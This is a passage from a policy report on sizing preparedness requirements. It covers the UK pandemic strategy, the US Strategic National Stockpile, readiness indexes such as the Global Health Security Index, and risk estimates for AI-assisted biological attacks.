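The academy had also suggested assessing how well prepared the country is, instead of how likely each risk is, and the government promised to pilot this by 2026. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) reported that work on the pilot had begun and that a group of advisers was being formed. If the pilot succeeds, it could bring British risk assessment much closer to capability-based planning.

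In March 2026 the UK government replaced the 2011 influenza plan with its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The government's announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, promises services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and bigger stocks of testing supplies. Under the old scenarios, these capabilities were unnecessary. Their value will depend on how many people they can reach in a day and how soon they can start.

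The largest pandemic exercise in British history, Exercise Pegasus, took place on three days in September and October 2025. It involved a fictional enterovirus, from a family that usually causes mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus began when the disease emerged, and participants had to consider how to contain it. It still used only one disease, and the government said that the lessons would apply to many others, as officials had once believed about influenza.

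A minister told the House of Lords in January that a fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026, with a full report to follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had asked for reports within three months of an exercise (*Inquiry Recommendations*). The recovery phase gives the government a reason to wait, but a winter report would still come more than a year after the first three phases.

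### AI as a chronic risk

The UK Government lists AI separately from pandemics. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term problems that can wear down the economy, security or way of life, including the effects of AI, changing cyber threats and the growth of engineering biology. Pandemics and other events that call for an emergency response, which the government calls acute risks, stay in the National Risk Register.

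The government considers estimates of probability and impact less useful for slow, connected risks, so it used workshops and imagined futures instead, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. In a sample scenario, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. Companies try to hire more defenders, but too few people have the skills, and many firms remain exposed. The government suggests that organisations write their own scenarios, project them up to twenty years ahead and choose their three most important responses.

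This deals with one of Hallett's complaints, because it makes planners think about how risks combine, but it does not produce a requirement. The sample scenario does not specify how many firms the attackers hit at once or how many defenders are missing, so nobody could use it to decide how many people to train.

The "chronic" label also suits a gradual rise in cyber crime better than an AI agent that breaks into several companies in a weekend. The UK Government recognises that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious, so officials could add AI's effects to the emergency scenarios for cyber attacks or epidemics. Otherwise, an emergency caused by AI could fit neither the chronic list nor the acute one, much as Covid-19 matched neither influenza nor SARS.

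## The US medical stockpile: requirements without the money to meet them

British planners had no requirement for mass testing, so they could not see that they lacked it. American health officials, by contrast, have worked out how much medicine they want for an anthrax attack or a nuclear explosion, but they have never had the money to buy it all.

The US health department set up the Strategic National Stockpile in 1999 with $51 million from Congress. By 2025 its contents were worth $11.9 billion. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department, keeps antibiotics, vaccines, antidotes, ventilators and protective clothing in warehouses at undisclosed locations. It sends them to states that run out of their own supplies or need a product that nobody sells commercially.

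### From a threat to a number of doses

The Department of Homeland Security has designated 17 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents as "material threats", meaning that they could do enough harm to affect national security. As GAO explained in a 2011 audit, the department then estimates how many people a severe but plausible attack would expose, and health officials model how many would fall ill or die. ASPR uses the results to set a requirement for each type of product, with advice from a group of experts from several departments.

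To take an invented example, suppose planners assume one attack that exposes 500,000 people, each of whom needs two pills a day for 60 days. They need 60 million pills, or twice that if they assume attacks on two cities. If they expect a quarter of the victims in the single attack to be too ill for pills by the time anyone detects it, they need fewer pills but also 125,000 courses of a stronger treatment.

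ASPR treats the actual quantities for each agent as sensitive, so GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), the main public audit of the stockpile, omits them. This secrecy is reasonable because an attacker could look for the gaps, but it means outsiders can't recalculate the requirement under other assumptions the way they can with the 47 dispensing centres in the homeland security targets.

Each year, officials compare the requirements with the inventory. Under procedures written in 2014, experts scored every product on how critical it was, how well it worked, how many other threats it could treat, how easy it was to use, and how hard and costly it was to keep. They recommended purchases three years ahead to fit the budget cycle. ASPR turned the recommendations into a spending plan, and senior officials decided what to leave out.

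### What the money bought

In fiscal years 2015 to 2021, the health department spent $4.8 billion on products for the stockpile, excluding Covid-19 relief funds. Nearly $3.5 billion of that, about three-quarters, was spent on products against anthrax and smallpox. GAO found that by July 2021 the stockpile held most of the types of product that experts had recommended in 2016, but had less than the recommended quantity of most of them. For five types, nobody had yet identified a treatment to buy.

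The annual reviews had also lapsed. ASPR began reorganising the expert group after 2017, partly because it thought the group took too long to make decisions, and then gave nobody the job of completing the reviews. ASPR missed three consecutive reviews that should have guided purchases for fiscal years 2020 to 2022, and officials used the 2016 review instead. When the reviews resumed, ASPR wrote them largely on its own. It raised the required quantities of three types of product in one review and returned them to their previous levels in the next. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO that the changes had no clear rationale.

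This lapse does not explain the shortage of masks in early 2020. Fiscal year 2020 began in October 2019, so almost everything in the warehouses that December dated from years when the reviews were guiding purchases, or from earlier still. Most of the protective equipment was left over from the 2009 influenza pandemic. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, when the system was working as designed, the department spent about $33 million on ventilators but made no purchase of protective equipment larger than $1 million.

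### Masks, ventilators and swabs

During the pandemic, federal officials decided that the stockpile should hold a 90-day supply of certain items. These goals are separate from the secret requirements and are the clearest public example of a target quantity. The last column below, which is not in the audit, shows how many days the stock would last at the daily use each goal implies.

| Item | Stock in December 2019 | 90-day goal | Days the stock would last |
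|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.5 billion | 0.3 |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 265 million | 1.6 |
| N95 respirators (close-fitting filter masks) | 12.6 million | 300 million | 4 |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 7 |
| Eye protection | 5.8 million | 18 million | 29 |
| Nasal swabs | None | 54 million | 0 |

The stockpile also had 19,000 ventilators, against a goal of 168,000.

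Each goal assumes a rate of use and a duration of 90 days. The duration should roughly match the time manufacturers need to catch up with demand, so a country with its own glove factories could hold fewer gloves. But the shortages in the table are too large for small errors in these assumptions to matter. Even if the goal for gloves was ten times too high, the stock would still have run out within four days.

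ASPR officials said they had never designed the stockpile for a long, nationwide emergency. That is a fair defence, since hospitals normally buy their own masks, and a stockpile meant for an attack on one or two cities would not need billions of gloves. Once the pandemic began, ASPR committed about $5.5 billion of relief money to protective equipment and ventilators. By February 2022 it had twice its goal for N95 respirators but less than a third of its goal for gowns. A month later it had about one day's supply of swabs.

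### Planning one agent at a time

A process that begins with a list of agents tends to direct money to the threats already on it. Officials told GAO that anthrax and smallpox received so much money partly because products for them existed, while treatments for other threats were still in development. Those products existed largely because the government had long prioritized the two diseases. Funding rules also favor listed threats, since BARDA, the part of ASPR that pays companies to develop new medicines, can use Project BioShield, one of its main funds, only for threats on the homeland security list.

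ASPR also deliberately keeps the requirements stable, because companies need a predictable customer before they will develop a medicine that only a government buys. One manufacturer made four anthrax and smallpox products that together accounted for $1.7 billion in spending, more than a third of the total spent on products. The 2016 review had put all four on a short list of purchases needed to keep production going. Each of these reasons is sensible, but together they make it hard for a new threat to displace an old one.

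Even so, supplies that work against many diseases, such as masks and gowns, cannot replace every specialised product. Botulism patients need an antitoxin that is not sold commercially. Victims of a nerve agent need an antidote at once, so ASPR keeps containers of it within an hour of more than 90 per cent of the US population.

States and hospitals use these specialised stocks. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes a patient in Louisiana who recovered from anthrax in 2024 after treatment that included an antibody from the stockpile. ASPR also sent anthrax vaccine to people who might have caught the disease while examining dead cattle in Wyoming in 2024 and in Utah this year. Smallpox vaccine was useful in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease.

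These cases are good evidence that the country needs some of each product, but they provide very little evidence of how much it needs. One patient in Louisiana would have needed the same antibody whether the stockpile held a hundred doses or a hundred thousand. The case for a large stockpile still depends on the modelled attack.

ASPR now wants to move towards broad-spectrum antivirals and other products that work against several threats, and towards vaccine technologies that companies can adapt quickly to a new disease. Together with work on emerging infections, these make up about 65 per cent of the $66.9 billion that it estimates federal health agencies need for medical countermeasures over five years. Most of that would pay for research and development. In the stockpile's budget for fiscal year 2025, anthrax and smallpox still took $282 million of the roughly $476 million available for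 products. In *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a report for Congress, Kuiken and Gottron (2023) accept that adaptable vaccines could reduce the need for some stocks, but point out that the government has to keep storing the existing products until the technology is proven.

### What an unfunded requirement hides

The experts who set the stockpile's requirements did not control its budget. In 2013, a working group of federal advisers warned that the stockpile faced more and more "unfunded requirements". Over the following decade, Congress appropriated about as much as presidents requested. The shortfall came mainly from the requests, which were too small because the stockpile had to compete with the health department's other priorities before they reached Congress. For fiscal year 2022, the department estimated that it needed $1.8 billion to maintain the inventory and add new products,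 but the stockpile received $845 million. One ASPR official said that meeting every requirement would cost billions of dollars more each year, but ASPR had never calculated the full cost.

In its reviews for 2020 and 2021, ASPR assumed unlimited money and manufacturing capacity and recommended closing all gaps without ranking them. Nobody could use these recommendations to decide what to buy first. A reader who knew only that the stockpile held most of the recommended products could wrongly conclude that the country was ready.

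US law requires the health secretary to stock what is "appropriate and practicable", and Kuiken and Gottron explain that the secretary interprets "practicable" according to the money available. The health department can therefore meet its legal duty while falling well short of its own requirements.

The published performance measures do not show what share of each required quantity the stockpile holds. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) reports that the agency met or beat all its stockpile targets for 2025. Those targets cover inventory accuracy, product safety, the response to recalls and the number of people trained. ASPR counted 29,354 people trained against a target of 1,500, but more than 25,000 of these were YouTube views of videos about kits for setting up temporary medical shelters, which ASPR stopped offering that same year.

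A more useful report would describe what the existing stock can do. Suppose the requirement is one million courses of a drug and the stockpile has 600,000. Officials could tell Congress that the stockpile can treat everyone in an attack that exposes up to 600,000 people, and how much it would cost to cover a larger attack. Congress could then decide whether the extra protection was worth the price, which it can't do if it knows only that there is a gap.

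### Buying the same medicine again

Medicines expire, so a purchase fills a gap only for a few years. The stock a country can sustain equals the amount it buys each year multiplied by the shelf life. The anthrax vaccine lasts four years and a smallpox pill lasts seven. To keep a million doses of anthrax vaccine, the government has to buy 250,000 every year. With a fixed budget, the stock stops growing once the earliest purchases start to expire.

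ASPR and the Food and Drug Administration reduce this cost by testing old stock and extending its expiry date if the medicine is still good. Extending shelf life from four years to five would raise the sustainable stock by a quarter at no extra purchase cost.

Even durable products need storage and maintenance. After the pandemic, ASPR owned about 158,000 ventilators and expected to pay $111 million a year to store, repair and manage them, or roughly $700 each. In fiscal year 2025, it spent $504 million of the stockpile's $980 million on operations and upkeep, excluding product purchases. It closed two warehouses for protective equipment and one for ultra-cold storage that year, which it expected to save about $48 million in 2026. As of 2022, it had no legal power to sell masks to hospitals before the masks expired and use the money for new ones.

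Successful research raises the stockpile's costs, because BARDA often pays for the first purchase of a new medicine but the stockpile then has to replace it. ASPR estimates that replacing 13 such products will cost $784 million in fiscal year 2027, up from $126 million in 2025. Without that money, companies may stop making products that have no other buyer, and the government would lose what it spent on developing them.

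### The stockpile in 2026

ASPR has since fixed the review process. It sent Congress improved reviews in May 2023 and March 2024. In them, it ranked threats and products, tracked stocks against the recommended quantities and showed what current funding could buy. In June 2024 it finished new procedures that set out what each agency contributes, and GAO then marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. These changes should give Congress a better account of the gaps in the stockpile, but they do not fill those gaps.

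The stockpile received $1.0 billion for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the administration requested $938 million, which is the same amount once you count salaries it moved to another part of the budget. ASPR plans to replace only the "highest priority expiring products". In an estimate published in July, ASPR itself put the stockpile's 2027 needs at $2.05 billion. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* reports that the estimate appeared while critics were attacking cuts to preparedness during outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola.

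That estimate deserves some caution, because it comes from the agency that would spend the money and does not account for competing priorities. But it may also be too low, because ASPR says it leaves out the cost of expanding the inventory to meet the requirements in full. The agency also cut its earlier cost estimates for four anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products because they did not match past budgets or existing manufacturing. These cuts make the plan more realistic, but they also make the shortfall look smaller without adding to the stockpile.

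In 2025 ASPR ended its "push packages", ready-packed containers of general supplies that it could get to any part of the country within 12 hours. They made up less than 5 per cent of the stockpile but were the fastest help available in most emergencies. ASPR is now encouraging states to build their own stockpiles. Health departments had already reported trouble finding out what the federal stockpile held and how to request it, in a survey for GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) answered by all 62 state, local and territorial departments that receive federal preparedness funding. The main guidance dated from 2014 and did not reflect which agency was now in charge.

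State stockpiles could put supplies closer to the people who need them. They suit masks and common antibiotics, which local hospitals can use before they expire. They would be wasteful for a rarely used antitoxin, because the states would together need to hold more than a single shared stockpile would, and each state's stock would need replacing every few years.

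## Scoring a country's readiness for AI with indicators

Officials who plan for anthrax or influenza imagine a specific event and then work out what they would need to respond. Some researchers who study AI risk instead measure what a country already has, such as hospital beds, laboratories and security staff, and turn the measurements into scores. Each measurement is an *indicator*, something officials can observe and use to estimate what they can't observe directly, such as readiness. This method avoids the argument over which attack to expect, but it doesn't show how many beds or staff the country needs, because that depends on the attack.

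### Avoid, defend, remedy

The approach owes much to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which argued that attempts to manage the risks of advanced AI had concentrated too much on controlling which models companies build, who may use them and what the models refuse to do. Such controls become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls also block good uses. The paper therefore calls for more effort on *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from a given model once people have access to it.

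Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its computers. The company can make this harder by keeping staff names and contact details private (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can plant false documents among the real ones, so a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't rely on them (remedy). For an attack on infrastructure, remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

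In Davis's invasion example, the defender fails if any of four components fails. Here the attacker has to get past three layers. If each layer independently halved the expected damage, an eighth of it would remain.

Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. They call the capacity to do this *resilience*. They present their lists of measures as an aid to brainstorming and do not judge which are worth adopting.

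### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure resilience country by country in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They reasoned that the danger from a model depends partly on where people use it. If a country copes well with cyber attacks, a developer might worry less about releasing a model with some hacking ability there. Governments could use the same assessment to decide what to invest in.

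The framework has three categories:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poor public health, heavy reliance on online services or the presence of terrorist groups.
- *Coping capacity* covers what a society can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and teams that handle cyber incidents.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers policies that reduce the risk over years, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

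Other research on resilience adds *transformative capacity*, the ability to change a system fundamentally rather than restore it. Gandhi and colleagues place this under adaptive capacity for now. Their examples include AI tools that find and deal with software flaws on a large scale.

To choose indicators, Gandhi and colleagues first define the quality they want to measure and consider how it would affect the harm. They then look for something measurable to represent it. For example, they use hospital beds per person to represent the health system's capacity, and infant mortality to represent the population's health. Some substitutes are weak, such as using the number of developers on the code-sharing website GitHub to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals, since most programmers do not work in security. They call their selection "indicative only".

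They also considered defining vulnerability as the harm a country would suffer if society made no meaningful response, but decided this would be too hard to put into practice. A planner could use that figure to work out what a response is worth, but nobody can estimate it without specifying the attack, so this definition would have required scenarios again.

The framework covers cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but found the available definitions too undeveloped. A country could therefore score well and still have no plan for an AI agent that breaks into companies' computer systems.

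### Australia's results

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data. Many of the biological entries come from the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics. These are some of the results:

| Category | Chemical and biological risks | Cyber risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | GHS Index score of 72.2% for healthcare capacity (5th in the world); 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees report cyber attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
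| Coping capacity | GHS Index scores of 82.2% for disease surveillance (2nd) and 61.1% for supply chains, including stockpiles (15th) | A national response centre open 24 hours a day; 1.8 million GitHub developers (19th) |
| Adaptive capacity | GHS Index score of 50% for oversight of research that could be misused (2nd), with no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale | 70% of businesses report preventive measures; 15% of government bodies met required security practices |

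Australia ranks fifth in the world on one indicator of healthcare capacity, but on another it has little more than half the average number of beds. It ranks second for research oversight mainly because other countries do so little; its own score is only 50 per cent and it has no DNA screening rule. One entry gives Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents a B-minus against a NATO standard and lists the grader only as "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model.

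The two figures on cyber security practices are not comparable either. Government bodies had to meet a defined set of practices, but a business could report a preventive measure without meeting any particular standard, so businesses may be no safer than the government.

Counting mentions of AI risk can overstate readiness. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Jaworski classified the discussion of that risk as substantive in only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports, so an official who treated mentions as a sign of readiness would overcount almost tenfold.

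Gandhi and colleagues conclude that Australia may have room to improve its medical stockpiles, its training for chemical and biological attacks, and its security practices across government. They could not judge whether the country was adequately prepared, because they had no "defined ideal state of resilience" to compare it with.

### The index that ranked the United States first

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched the GHS Index on 24 October 2019. It was tested unusually soon, when Covid-19 appeared weeks later. The launch announcement, the GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), reported an average score of 40.2 out of 100 across 195 countries. The United States ranked first and Britain second, as Yamey and Wenham noted in *TIME* in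 July 2020.

The United States scored 83.5 overall, even though it ranked 175th for access to healthcare and received zero for public confidence in government. The overall score is a weighted average, so excellent laboratories can make up for public distrust. They may not do so during an epidemic, because better testing achieves much less if people refuse to isolate after a positive test. An average hides this problem, since three scores of 100 and one of zero, weighted equally, still come to 75.

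### Scores and deaths

Early comparisons with Covid-19 outcomes looked bad for the Global Health Security Index. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found no link and three found fewer deaths. One study counts twice because its result reversed during the pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) examined 177 countries and found no meaningful association between preparedness measures, including the index, and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

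Better-prepared countries reported more Covid-19 deaths partly because they count their dead more completely; preparation probably did not make them less safe. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate that high-income countries reported about 75 per cent of their Covid-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. At those rates, two countries with 10,000 deaths each would report 7,500 and 900. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, which Covid-19 hit hardest.

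Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in an earlier study, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023). They compared estimates of each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, with the number it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age. Higher scores went with slightly more deaths before this age adjustment (a correlation of 0.11) and with fewer after it (−0.39). The second correlation remained once the researchers allowed for national income. The United States came 41st of 57 high-income countries.

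This result is less secure than it looks, because it disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, and because two of the researchers, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had also written the index's 2021 edition. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found independent support in major European Union countries and Britain. Higher scores correlated with higher death rates early in the pandemic (0.52) but with lower ones by July 2021 (−0.55).

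The newest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024 and suggests that the score partly measures wealth and good government. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the study looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. A minister can therefore use the index to see roughly which group a country belongs to, but there is little good evidence that a country would have saved lives by raising its score while staying otherwise the same.

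### The reply

The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that ranking first had never meant a country was adequately prepared, and that capacity helps little if leaders do not use it. A later GHS Index explanation added that American leaders had failed to check whether capacities on paper would work. Officials had not sufficiently refilled the stockpile of protective equipment after 2009, and federal rules kept capable laboratories from using their own Covid-19 tests until 29 February 2020. The index also covered only national capacities, although local governments often lead the response to health emergencies.

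This defence is fair for the politics, since nobody could have scored in advance what a president would say about masks. It is weaker for the stockpile, which was short of masks whoever was in charge. The index relies on public information, so a question about how long supplies would last could have exposed the shortage if the figures were public.

### What scores are good for

The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) reports answers to 190 questions about each of 54 African countries. The index's team now describes its work as "Measuring capacities not predicting outcomes", and this newest edition no longer ranks countries. The average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and the number of countries with an agency responsible for laboratory safety rose from one to 12. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country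 is Adequately Prepared* (2026) adds that 85 per cent have an agency to approve new vaccines and treatments, but only 22 per cent have a public plan for handling a surge of supplies in an emergency.

Findings like these are the best reason to keep such indexes. A country with no agency to approve vaccines would need one in almost any epidemic, so a planner can act on the finding without choosing a scenario. The overall score is harder to interpret, because a percentage rise does not mean that a country could treat that many more patients or contain an outbreak that much larger. The Brown University Pandemic Center calls Africa nearly 30 per cent more prepared than five years ago, which matches the rise in the average score.

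Another problem with rankings of AI readiness is that they disagree. *Are We Ready for AI?*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, compares seven leading indexes of AI readiness and governance and finds average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent, which means that one index accounts for 11 to 22 per cent of the variation in another. The paper also warns that governments may "invest for the index", for example by publishing a strategy that earns points instead of hiring staff.

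Newer tools may reduce the disagreement by focusing on one field. GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from a research centre at Oxford University, lets countries assess their own readiness for AI in cyber security. Self-assessment draws on local knowledge but, as with the self-ratings of US states, it allows officials to rate themselves too generously.

### From an indicator to a requirement

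The GHS Index gives a country full marks for its epidemiology workforce if it has at least one field epidemiologist, a specialist who investigates outbreaks, for every 200,000 people. Australia, with about 27 million people, needs 135 of them for full marks. The threshold does not depend on how many cases they would have to investigate, which a scenario would specify.

Suppose that a country of 20 million people has 100 field epidemiologists, just enough for full marks. An outbreak begins with ten new cases a day, and one epidemiologist can investigate two cases a day. The government wants them to investigate every case on the day it appears until it has trained extra contact tracers to take over. The calculation is then:

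epidemiologists needed = new cases a day ÷ cases each can investigate a day

The table uses invented figures to show the requirement on the day the extra tracers are ready. It ignores how tracing would slow the outbreak.

| Days to train extra tracers | Cases double every | New cases that day | Epidemiologists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 days | 80 | 40 |
| 15 | 3 days | 320 | 160 |
| 30 | 5 days | 640 | 320 |
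| 30 | 3 days | 10,240 | 5,120 |

The country scores 100 per cent in every row, but it has enough epidemiologists only in the first. In the third row it has a capability gap of 220 people, which it could close by hiring or by halving the time it takes to train tracers. No government would keep 5,120 field epidemiologists on standby for the outbreak in the fourth row, so the country would have to train tracers faster or find another way to slow the disease.

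This comparison takes the 100 people the country already has from the indicator and the work they face from the scenario. To set a budget using Australia's figure of 15 per cent for government security practices, planners would likewise need to estimate how many government bodies attackers might reach at once and how long each could manage without its computers.

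## Biosecurity: sizing for attacks that AI could make more likely

To size defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, planners need to know how often such attacks might happen and how large they might be. Both are very uncertain. In the largest public experiment, AI did not clearly help beginners with laboratory work. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and one leading developer believes its newer models could help someone make a known weapon.

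### How much AI helps

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

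Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Allowing for the margin of error, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the unaided rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

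Trained scientists may also be a greater concern than beginners, because a model that cannot give an undergraduate a virologist's skills might still save a trained scientist weeks of work. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases in which people hid their location and sought Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous.

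Anthropic uses two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches the lower one if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model had reached the lower threshold and, "with some uncertainty", that it had not reached the higher one.

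The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the test results. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. However, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In two test scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Such opinions deserve some caution because, in the 2025 trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced.

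Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but wants to know what score would have counted as crossing it and doubts that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had revised that threshold in August, so its judgments before and after that date are not strictly comparable. A government can therefore treat a developer's thresholds as a warning sign, but cannot use them to estimate how many attacks to expect.

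### A model with six parameters

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, tries to turn test results into estimates of harm. The model covers a single danger, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves out government weapons programmes and agents such as anthrax. Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups and multiplies six parameters together. For people with a science or engineering degree, the central figures are:

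| Parameter | Today | With a future AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share whom safeguards or police would still stop | 33% | 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

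The "coach" is a future AI system that can teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack. It changes two of the parameters, making this group 22 times as dangerous. The total risk rises less because trained biologists already have much of the skill and become only twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory. Across all three groups, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent today (roughly once in 670 years) to about 1 per cent with the coach (once in a century).

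Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are averages over many possible years, and in most of those years nobody would die. They come from simulations that draw each parameter from a range, so multiplying the central figures gives a somewhat different total. With the coach, Righetti's 90 per cent range for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 8,000. The analysis they reviewed already contained figures, so their rough agreement is weaker support than eleven separate estimates would have been.

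The scenario assumes a trial would find that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The 2025 trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, used a harmless virus and found a slightly lower success rate with AI than without it. At the top of the trial's margin of error, the success rate with AI would have been about 17 per cent, just over ten percentage points above the rate without it. An effect of that size looks unlikely for mid-2025 models, but the trial does not rule it out.

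Because the parameters are multiplied together, halving either the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic or the deaths per epidemic halves the expected deaths. Safeguards on AI models can reduce how many people are able or willing to try. A country's health defences mainly affect the last two parameters. Early detection and protective equipment can stop an attack from growing into an epidemic, and treatment can reduce the deaths if it does. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. At that rate, a capacity that cut expected deaths by 1 per cent would be worth about $170 million a year today and $1.2 billion a year with the coach.

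The AI coach makes an epidemic more likely but no larger. A stockpile sized for one epidemic would therefore still be big enough, although a government should be willing to pay much more to keep it full. The stockpile needs to grow only if AI also makes attacks more severe or makes several happen at once. If attacks are independent and come once a century on average, the chance of two in the same year is only about 1 in 20,000. But an attacker who can start an outbreak in one city may be able to start outbreaks in three, and those would not be independent. Righetti also estimates that expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year if AI helped attackers find new viruses as well as make known ones.

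### RAND's Viral Uplift exercise

RAND instead started from a scenario in which an AI-generated virus had escaped by accident and caused a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of this exercise, called Viral Uplift, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Participants in this series of exercises act as the US president's most senior security advisers and recommend what the government should do.

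Participants' recommendations depended on how they judged a few disputed questions: whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers, what would justify escalation against another state, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

From the discussions, Shenk and colleagues identified capabilities that the government could develop, including monitoring the spread of AI-enabled weapons, improving biological surveillance and early warning, and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence. Participants gave early warning the highest priority. The researchers also proposed playbooks for how officials could use these capabilities to address the disputed questions.

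That takes the exercise about as far as Davis's list of seven missions. The published summary lists the capabilities but gives no quantities. An early-warning requirement would need to specify how much of the population to cover and how many infections are acceptable before the alarm. A monitoring requirement would need to specify how many weapons programmes the country must follow at once, and a playbook would need to specify who decides what and within how many hours.

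In the story, officials would have to respond to the pandemic and watch the weapons race at the same time. If tracing the origin of the outbreak took 30 specialists and examining each suspected weapons programme took 20 (both figures are invented), the pandemic and four programmes would together need 110 people, many with the same rare training. An agency that planned for each job separately could count the same people five times.

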